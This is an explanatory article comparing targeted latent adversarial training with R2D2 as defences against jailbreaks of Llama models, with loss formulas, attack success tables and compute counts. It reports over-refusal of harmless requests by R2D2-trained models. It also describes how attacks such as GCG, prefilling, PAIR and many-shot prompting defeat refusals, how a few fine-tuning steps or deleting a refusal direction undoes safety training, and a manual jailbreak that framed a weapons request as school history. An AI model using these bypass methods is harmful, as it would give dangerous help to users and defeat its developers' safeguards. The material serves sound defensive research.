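# Targeted latent adversarial training compared with R2D2 as a defence against jailbreaks

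## Jailbreak attacks and adversarial training with R2D2

Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) fine-tunes a large language model to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get round the refusal. An automated adversary alters the numbers the model computes between its input and its output to push it toward a harmful answer, and training adjusts the model so that it refuses anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared targeted LAT with R2D2, an earlier form of adversarial training, on Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. They reported that targeted LAT made the model more resistant to attack on average than R2D2 did, and used a small fraction of the compute.

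### Refusals and how they fail

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or weapons instructions. Refusal training uses pairs of answers to the same harmful request, and each update makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give harmful help despite this training. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response graded as harmful.

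The grader is normally another language model, and different graders can give very different ASRs. On one of their attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues measured an ASR of 20.8% for the unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat with one automatic grader and 94.9% with another. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the length of the graded response could shift the string-matching scores of earlier work by up to 30%. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found automatic safety judgments unreliable when a fine-tuned model produces incoherent text. An ASR is therefore best compared with other figures from the same set-up, not treated as a property of the model.

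One explanation for why trained refusals fail is that fine-tuning suppresses a harmful capability without removing it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that a few opening words can make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their 330 test instructions. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each token (a word or part of a word) of harmful answers, and found that the two differed mostly over the first few tokens. Ordinary training does little to change later tokens, because human-written examples rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no feedback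 on what it would write after a different opening.

Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and its ASR went from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Six steps could hardly have taught the model everything it now helped with, so it presumably had most of that knowledge already. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that the training data need not be harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues, borrowing an image from earlier work, describe fine-tuning as changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. None of this proves that every refusal is shallow, but *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in longer conversations, still starts from the view that refusals in current models are shallow.

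### The six attacks

The 2024 comparison used six attacks, which differ in what they change and in how much access they need.

A direct request is the harmful request with nothing added or disguised. In PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement), a second language model rewrites the request, reads the target model's reply and tries again. Both attacks require only the ability to send the target model messages and read its replies.

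Prefilling supplies a compliant start to the answer without changing the request, and the model has to continue from there. The attacker needs control over how the model generates text, which anyone running an open-weight model has and some commercial interfaces have also offered.

AutoPrompt appends a string of tokens to the request and improves it by repeated substitutions, which it chooses using the model's gradients, so it requires the model's weights. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also requires the weights and searches for a string to append, but it selects candidate substitutions differently. A string found on one model sometimes works on another whose weights are secret. The last attack combines GCG with many-shot prompting, which fills the input with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. This attack requires a model that accepts long inputs,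 and it needs the weights only for GCG.

Several of these attacks target the first few tokens of the response, where safety training has most of its effect. GCG optimises only for an affirmative opening and relies on the model to continue with the harmful answer. Prefilling inserts the opening directly. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the ASR against safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer.

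### Adversarial training and R2D2

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. An inner search alters the input until the model fails, and an outer update changes the weights so that the model behaves well on the altered input. The two alternate, so the search always runs against the current model and not against last week's. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula:

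$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $f$, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right output and $\delta$ for the alteration. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the output is wrong, and $T(x)$ is the set of alterations the adversary can make. With language models, the inner search is usually for the $\delta$ that makes one particular harmful answer as likely as possible, rather than one that causes just any wrong output.

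For a language model, the obvious choice of $T(x)$ is the set of strings one could append to a request, and the obvious way to search it is GCG. But GCG is slow. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that generating a single string takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with seven billion parameters. An earlier group had tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, with poor results. R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside their benchmark, reduces the time needed by starting the search from scratch as rarely as possible.

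R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of an input string $x_i$ and a target $t_i$, the beginning of a harmful answer. At every training step, the algorithm draws eight cases at random and runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current model. The improved strings stay in the pool, so when a case is drawn again, the search resumes where it left off. Over the 500 steps of the original run, an average case is drawn about 22 times and so receives a little over a hundred rounds of GCG. To keep the strings varied, the algorithm also resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps.

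After each round of attacks comes the update to the model, which minimises the sum of three losses. Two of them use the freshly updated strings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The "away" loss is close to zero when the harmful target has almost no probability and rises steeply as that probability nears one, so it directly opposes what GCG has just done. The "toward" loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. A model could easily keep both losses low by refusing everything, so the third loss preserves its usefulness through ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations.

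The R2D2 training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. If each step had required eight new GCG strings at 20 minutes each, generating the strings alone would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and followed the training recipe of Zephyr-7B, an open model tuned for helpfulness with no training to avoid harm. The resulting model had an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat. In February 2024 that was the best result against GCG for any defence built into a model. Its results against other attacks were less consistent. The figures below are ASRs in per cent from the full results on 400 text behaviours, where the GCG numbers differ slightly from those above. TAP is an attack related to PAIR that explores several rewordings at once.

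| Attack | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 helped against every attack, but less against attacks unlike the one used in training. It cut GCG's success rate by a factor of more than twelve and PAIR's by less than a fifth. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robust training may need to include several different attacks. As the last column shows, Llama-2-7B-chat was already much harder to break with PAIR than the R2D2 model was. In the later comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama-2-7B-chat itself, so the 2024 HarmBench figures do not apply to their version.

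R2D2 at first seemed to reduce usefulness only modestly. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Xhonneux and colleagues found a larger loss of usefulness when they wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a request for a story, in the clipped imperative style of HarmBench. The R2D2 model often refused them, a problem known as over-refusal. Common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, can miss this problem because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model refuses far less without it. The model answered the same requests when they were worded politely, but it also answered some politely worded harmful requests. This suggests that it had partly learned to respond to the grammar of its training prompts instead of their content.

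### From tokens to embeddings

Even with a persistent pool, most of R2D2's compute goes into the search. Tokens are discrete, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama-2's, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. Gradients indicate which way to move a token's vector to make the harmful answer more likely, but there is rarely a real token at the resulting point. GCG can therefore use gradients only to shortlist substitutions, and must then run the model on each candidate to see which one works. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) and 5 backward passes (which compute gradients) for each adversarial example in R2D2. That is 513 forward passes per round of GCG, nearly all of them used to test candidates.

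Embedding-space adversarial training (EAT) drops the requirement that the altered input be text. A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. EAT adds a small perturbation $\delta_i$ to each of these vectors, with a cap $\epsilon$ on its size, and since vectors vary continuously the search can simply follow the gradient:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \log f(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{t})\big)$$

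Each step, of size $\alpha$, makes the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ a little more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues, who call the approach continuous adversarial training, took ten such steps per example, which required ten forward and ten backward passes. By their count, an R2D2 example takes about 128 times as much computation. Their ratio for whole training runs, 299 to 1, is less reliable because it assumes 2,000 iterations with a batch size of 256 for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight updated strings in each.

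The outer update keeps R2D2's structure, with a "toward" loss, an "away" loss and training on UltraChat to keep the model useful. But Xhonneux and colleagues changed the formula for the "away" loss because they couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful with the original.

Embedding-space training largely helped against text attacks, which was not obvious in advance because users cannot type perturbed embeddings. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after this training and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model, but the test used only 40 requests, so the difference is between 4 successes and 16. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B remained vulnerable to PAIR after the same training. Fine-tuning Gemma, a smaller model, without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the perturbations rather than the extra data. Sheshadri and colleagues built on this method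 by perturbing hidden layers as well as embeddings.

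## How targeted latent adversarial training works

Llama-2-7B passes each token's embedding through 32 layers, each of which adds to a running vector for that token, and these vectors are called the residual stream. Embedding-space training perturbs them before the first layer, while latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs them deeper in the model, where they carry information about meaning and context as well as the identity of each token.

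To write this down, Sheshadri and colleagues cut the model in two. The first part, $f_\theta$, maps a text $x$ to latent activations, one vector for each token. The second part, $g_\theta$, maps those activations to a probability distribution over outputs. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ at the cut, and training looks for weights $\theta$ that give the right output $y$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

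This is the usual adversarial training objective, except that the perturbation is applied to the activations instead of the input. Splitting the model at a single layer is a simplification, because the method perturbs several layers at once and each perturbation acts on activations that earlier ones have already changed.

### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

The method builds on *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which addressed the problem that nobody can search all possible inputs for the few that make a model fail. A model compresses its inputs into a smaller set of concepts, so a failure that only a rare input would trigger may need only a small change to the activations. An adversary that perturbs activations can also produce ones that no real input would, which extends the training beyond anything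 a search over text could find. Casper and colleagues used these perturbations to prepare the model for inputs they could not predict, not to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

Their adversary was untargeted: it looked for the perturbation that most increased the loss on the good answer $y$.

$$\max_{\delta_i} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This adversary succeeds whenever the model departs from the good answer. If $y$ is a refusal, the perturbed model might comply with the request, change the subject or produce gibberish. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. Their results also gave limited reason to expect much benefit from perturbing hidden layers in language models. On a measure that combines ordinary accuracy with robustness to new attacks, LAT's improvement was 68% larger than that of input-space training for an image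 classifier, but only about 1% larger than that of embedding-space training for a text classifier.

Targeted LAT gives the adversary a specific bad answer $\tilde{y}$ and has it minimise the loss on that answer:

$$\min_{\delta_i} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Making the model produce gibberish no longer helps the adversary. It has to find activations that lead the model to write the harmful answer, and those are the states in which a developer most wants the model to refuse.

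### The training data

A targeted adversary needs a harmful answer for every request, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a dataset of triples: a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. They gave Mistral-7B examples from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had it write more. They kept requests of medium length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group to avoid near-duplicates. They used Zephyr-7B to generate the harmful answers because its makers had not trained it to avoid harm, and they instructed Llama-2-7B-chat to write the refusals.

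The requests in this dataset contain no jailbreaks. R2D2 trains on the kind of string that GCG produces, whereas targeted LAT uses neither GCG strings nor prefilled answers during training. Any resistance the model gains to those attacks must therefore carry over from training with the perturbations.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of triples. Following the paper's notation, let $x$ be the request, $c$ the refusal (the "chosen" answer) and $r$ the harmful answer (the "rejected" one). With the weights held fixed, the adversary searches for the perturbation that minimises the attack loss:

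$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. In the jailbreak experiments, the "targeted" adversary therefore pushes the model toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal.

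The adversary searches for $\delta$ using projected gradient descent. At each step, it moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that lowers the attack loss. If the L2 norm (Euclidean length) of $\delta$ then exceeds a bound $\epsilon$, the adversary shrinks $\delta$ back to the bound. Without a bound, it could overwrite the activations completely, and the model would have nothing left of the request to respond to. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound by trying a range of values.

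For the jailbreak experiments, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, optimising the four perturbations jointly with a separate bound for each layer. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and after some experimenting they chose four, spaced roughly evenly through the model. The full method, RT-EAT-LAT, also perturbs the embeddings. They tried adding LAT to R2D2 as well, but the training became unstable.

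The adversary perturbs the model's activations only at the tokens of the request. Its loss depends mainly on the harmful answer, while the model's loss depends mainly on the refusal. These two texts have different words in the same positions, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one would make little sense when applied to the other. Perturbing the request still affects everything after it, because the model uses the request's activations to generate each later token.

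Next, the perturbations stay fixed and the weights change. The update minimises the defence loss, which is the attack loss with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P\big(c \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(r \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

These are the "toward" and "away" terms of refusal training, computed with the adversary's perturbations applied. The same update includes a loss on harmless conversations, computed without perturbations. Each batch gets new perturbations, so the method doesn't keep a pool of stored attacks as R2D2 does with its strings. The adversary is used only during training, and the trained model runs like any other, with different weights.

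In one later implementation, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the adversary takes 16 gradient steps per attack under an L2 bound of 6.0, and training makes four weight updates before the next attack. The objective subtracts the loss on the harmful answer from the loss on the refusal, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues use the $\log(1-P)$ form. Once the harmful answer is very unlikely, the $\log(1-P)$ term has almost no further effect, but with plain subtraction the model can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making that answer even less likely.

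### A worked example

Suppose that, without any perturbation, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.95 and the harmful answer 0.02. These numbers are invented, and they are much higher than real ones would be for whole answers, since the probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Using natural logarithms, the two losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\ln 0.02 - \ln(1-0.95) = 3.91 + 3.00 = 6.91$$

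$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\ln 0.95 - \ln(1-0.02) = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07$$

The defence loss is nearly zero because the model already produces the target response, so it would learn very little from this example in ordinary refusal training.

The adversary now finds a perturbation under which the refusal has a probability of 0.20 and the harmful answer 0.60:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\ln 0.60 - \ln(1-0.20) = 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73$$

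$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\ln 0.20 - \ln(1-0.60) = 1.61 + 0.92 = 2.53$$

The attack loss has fallen from 6.91 to 0.73, and the defence loss has risen from 0.07 to 2.53. The request provided almost no training signal before the perturbation but now produces a large gradient, which the weight update uses to restore the refusal in the perturbed state.

An untargeted adversary might lower the refusal's probability to the same 0.20 while the harmful answer's reaches only 0.03, with the rest going to irrelevant text. The defence loss would then be 1.61 + 0.03 = 1.64. The model would still learn to restore its refusal, but the "away" term would contribute almost nothing, so training would do little to make the harmful answer less likely.

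### Keeping the model useful

As in R2D2, the loss on harmless conversations is meant to keep the model from refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues used two versions of this loss, both with conversations from UltraChat.

For Llama-2 they used ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the answer $y$ that UltraChat gives to each harmless request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, SFT}} = -\log P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x))\big)$$

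For Llama-3 they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\Big[P\big(y \mid g_{\theta^*}(f_{\theta^*}(x))\big) \,\Big\|\, P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x))\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and UltraChat's answer uses the second. Fine-tuning pushes the second word's probability toward 1, whereas the KL penalty is zero as long as the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, whichever word UltraChat used. Fine-tuning can therefore lower a strong model's quality toward that of its training data, while the penalty only keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested this as the likely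 advantage of the KL version, which they found generally gave better results. Their Llama-2 and Llama-3 models differ in this part of the training recipe as well as in starting point.

### Whether the target matters

To find out what the target contributes, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct both with the full method and with an adversary that only pushed the model away from refusing. They did not run R2D2 on Llama-3, so these results compare only the two adversaries. The ASRs in the attack rows are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

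| | Refusal training only | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many-shot | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy (higher is better) | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |

The target made the largest difference against prefilling and GCG. Prefilling succeeded more than five times as often against the untargeted version as against the targeted one, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. Against the other attacks, the untargeted version did about as well or somewhat worse, and the gap was clearest for PAIR. However, targeted LAT lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points compared with refusal training alone, while untargeted LAT hardly changed it.

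The prefilling result fits the arithmetic of the worked example. Prefilling puts the model partway into a harmful answer, and only the targeted adversary reliably creates states in which the model is about to give one. Untargeted LAT did worse against prefilling and GCG than refusal training with no adversary, which is harder to explain.

A target may also be too narrow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful response, including role-play, code and answers in other languages, whereas training with a fixed target mostly covers direct compliance. Their adversary uses no target text. It learns vectors to add at an early layer so that each causes a large change in a later layer and different vectors cause different changes.

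They compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: with no adversary, with one direction aimed at a fixed target, with all 512 of their learned directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those. The single targeted direction worked better than no adversary, and both larger sets worked clearly better still. The set of 64 did as well as the full 512, which suggests that variety mattered more than number. In their main tests, the gap between targeted LAT and their own method was largest on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. The original Qwen model had a harmfulness score of 23.3 on this attack (lower is safer), compared with 19.9 for the model trained with targeted LAT and 6.3 for theirs.

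The four-way comparison is a little unfair to targeted LAT as used by Sheshadri and colleagues, who fitted a separate perturbation to each request, at several layers and with a different harmful answer each time. This gives more variety than a single direction. Still, the two ablations are compatible. Pushing the model toward harmful behaviour seems to work better than only pushing it away from refusals, and one written answer per request is probably not the best way to specify that behaviour.

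### Removal or suppression

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT helps to remove the neural circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. If fine-tuning only puts a wrapper around harmful capabilities, training against perturbed activations might act on the capabilities themselves. They acknowledged that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and left the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

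Low attack success rates reveal little about whether targeted LAT removes a model's ability to write the harmful answer or makes the model refuse more reliably, because either change can lower the defence loss equally. The paper also applied targeted LAT to removing backdoors and to unlearning. In the unlearning tests, retraining on two examples recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% without LAT. As with refusals that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo, this quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge survived with or without LAT, and that LAT made it harder to bring back.

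*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, also found that LAT had a modest effect. It tested circuit breaking, another way of suppressing unwanted knowledge, with and without LAT. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although the one with LAT tended to resist some text-based attacks better.

Earlier research had found that chat models encode refusal largely along a single direction in their activations, and that deleting this direction stops them refusing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful and harmless instructions before and after LAT. The difference between the two kinds of instruction became concentrated in fewer dimensions after LAT, although they had expected LAT to spread the encoding out and so make it harder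 to delete. In all the models they tested, the refusal direction extracted from the LAT model was also more effective at suppressing refusals than the one from the original model. When they deleted it from the LAT model, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests.

LAT seems to sharpen the model's representation of refusal more than it removes the harmful capabilities that refusal blocks. This doesn't count against LAT as a defence against jailbreaks, since someone who can only send text cannot delete a direction from the activations. Abbas and colleagues studied untargeted LAT at a single layer, so their finding applies to the targeted method only by analogy.

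## Robustness, capability and compute in the 2024 comparison

Sheshadri and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-chat in four ways. Refusal training (RT) applied the "toward" and "away" losses to harmful requests with no adversary. R2D2 trained the model against GCG strings. RT-EAT added embedding perturbations to refusal training, and RT-EAT-LAT also perturbed four hidden layers. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested them all with the same six attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct they ran refusal training and RT-EAT-LAT but not R2D2, so the comparison with R2D2 covers only Llama-2.

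### Attack success rates

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on Llama-2 in per cent. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which estimates how much the average of three runs would vary if someone repeated the training. The last row is the plain average across the six attacks.

| Attack | Original model | RT | R2D2 | RT-EAT | RT-EAT-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
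| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| GCG with many-shot | 20.8 | 10.2 ± 5.1 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Average | 15.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Refusal training alone seemed to help against PAIR and prefilling, but its results varied a lot from run to run. Against GCG and AutoPrompt, the retrained model did no better than the original. All three adversarial methods brought the average attack success rate below 3%.

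Sheshadri and colleagues report that, compared with R2D2, RT-EAT-LAT did "as well or better on all but one measure". This is correct across the six attacks and three capability measures. The exception is AutoPrompt, which never succeeded against R2D2 and succeeded 0.6% of the time against RT-EAT-LAT. The two methods tie on direct requests and on GCG. The GCG tie is perhaps the most impressive result in the table, because R2D2 trains on GCG strings and RT-EAT-LAT does not.

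Some of these differences are much more certain than others. The combined standard error of two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For PAIR this is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.7$, so the 4.0-point gap between R2D2 and RT-EAT-LAT is six combined standard errors. The gap is about three combined standard errors for many-shot attacks and about two for prefilling, which is weak evidence with only three runs per method. RT-EAT-LAT's small deficit on AutoPrompt is one and a half. Its clear advantage over R2D2 is therefore against PAIR, an attack on which R2D2 had also done poorly in HarmBench. The standard errors cover only variation between training runs and don't account for grading mistakes.

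### The choice of grader

StrongReject produced these figures by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each jailbreak worked. Its designers wanted to avoid counting failed attacks as successes, but when Sheshadri and colleagues checked responses by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks might be false positives. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the table shows, and grading errors could explain part of a difference such as 0.7% against 1.9%.

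They also graded the responses with the HarmBench classifier, which labels far more attacks as successful. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same classifier and found that it also makes the opposite error, sometimes labelling harmful answers as safe.

| Attack, HarmBench grader | Original model | RT | R2D2 | RT-EAT | RT-EAT-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 4.9 ± 2.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
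| PAIR | 39.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.0 ± 0.7 | 17.7 ± 0.8 | 5.0 ± 0.2 |
| Prefilling | 59.4 | 22.6 ± 9.6 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 14.6 ± 9.5 | 12.2 ± 4.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 22.9 | 28.5 ± 14.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 0.0 | 2.1 ± 0.4 |
| GCG | 41.7 | 49.0 ± 24.0 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 8.0 ± 1.3 | 1.8 ± 0.7 |
| GCG with many-shot | 94.9 | 45.8 ± 18.1 | 11.1 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Average | 43.0 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

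With this grader, the absolute numbers roughly triple, but the ranking of the five models by average stays the same. R2D2's average is about two and a half times that of RT-EAT-LAT with either grader. The gaps on PAIR and many-shot become wider and clearer. However, R2D2's lead on AutoPrompt grows to 1.4 points, and it also leads on direct requests by a negligible 0.3 points, so RT-EAT-LAT does better on all but two measures rather than "all but one measure".

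### What the hidden layers add

RT-EAT is a harder baseline for targeted LAT to beat than R2D2, because it uses the same compute as RT-EAT-LAT and provides most of the same robustness. With StrongReject, RT-EAT had lower ASRs than R2D2 on PAIR, prefilling and many-shot, and higher ones on GCG and AutoPrompt. RT-EAT-LAT, which also perturbs the hidden layers, lowered the ASR from 3.0% to 2.5% on PAIR, from 4.3% to 2.9% on prefilling and from 0.7% to 0.6% on AutoPrompt. Each of those changes is smaller than one combined standard error. Only the drop on GCG, from 1.9% to 0.7%, stands out from the noise, at a little over two combined standard errors.

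The results differ with the HarmBench grader. RT-EAT is no better than R2D2 against PAIR (17.7% and 18.0%), while RT-EAT-LAT is at 5.0%, a gap of about fifteen combined standard errors. The improvement against GCG, from 8.0% to 1.8%, is also much larger than the noise. On average over six attacks, the embedding perturbations account for about two thirds of the improvement over R2D2 with StrongReject, but only about a third with the HarmBench grader.

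It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth without reading the PAIR responses. RT-EAT may often have given on-topic answers that were too vague to be much use, which the HarmBench classifier counted as harmful and StrongReject did not. In that case, the hidden-layer perturbations mostly removed borderline answers. Alternatively, StrongReject may have missed some successful jailbreaks. The Llama-2 table also has no version that perturbs hidden layers alone, so the comparison shows only what perturbing them adds when the embeddings are perturbed too.

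### Capability costs

Sheshadri and colleagues measured capability using MMLU for knowledge, a single-turn version of MT-Bench for conversation, and the share of harmless requests the model complied with. They had GPT-4 write the harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. MMLU and compliance scores are percentages here, and MT-Bench scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

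| Llama-2 | Original model | RT | R2D2 | RT-EAT | RT-EAT-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.6 ± 1.2 | 44.1 ± 0.1 | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 45.4 ± 0.1 |
| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.632 ± 0.045 | 0.569 ± 0.029 | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.586 ± 0.007 |
| Compliance | 97.6 | 93.6 ± 3.5 | 93.8 ± 2.1 | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 96.2 ± 1.6 |

RT-EAT-LAT scored higher than R2D2 on all three measures, although only the MMLU difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Its weak point is MT-Bench, where its score fell from 0.633 to 0.586, while RT-EAT lost only about a quarter as much. The two methods' MT-Bench scores differ by nearly five combined standard errors, so with StrongReject as the grader, the best-supported effect of extending the perturbations to hidden layers on Llama-2 is a loss of conversational quality. The robustness gain that accompanies this loss is larger when measured with the HarmBench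 grader.

R2D2's compliance rate of 93.8% is surprisingly high given its reputation for over-refusal. The R2D2 model that Mazeika and colleagues released, built on Mistral 7B, answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues gave it. The two tests used different requests and counted refusals differently, so they don't show whether the Llama-2 version in this comparison was less prone to refuse, but they suggest that over-refusal in the released model is weak evidence of over-refusal in the Llama-2 version.

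On Llama-3, the full method lowered MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3% and MT-Bench from 0.839 to 0.829, and left compliance almost unchanged at 99.8%. Refusal training without an adversary kept all three scores close to their original levels, so the KL penalty did not prevent a drop in MMLU once the targeted adversary was present. This drop was larger than the one-point loss on Llama-2, which started from a much lower score.

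In return, prefilling success on Llama-3 fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, though refusal training alone accounts for most of that fall. The adversary made more difference against PAIR, which succeeded 8.9% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the full method. With the HarmBench grader, these rates were 54.0%, 60.3% and 9.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found the model trained with the full method relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as a question about school history.

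### Counting compute in passes

Sheshadri and colleagues measured compute by counting every forward and backward pass during training, with refusal training set to 1. R2D2 came to 6,558 on this scale, and RT-EAT and RT-EAT-LAT each came to 9. Perturbing hidden layers adds no passes because one backward pass yields the gradients for every perturbed layer. Their statement that the method needed over 700 times fewer passes comes from dividing 6,558 by 9, which gives about 729.

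The counting method comes from Xhonneux and colleagues. Their separate formulas for forward and backward passes add up to:

$$N = T\,\big[\,2(u + 2h) + hk(B+1) + hk\,\big]$$

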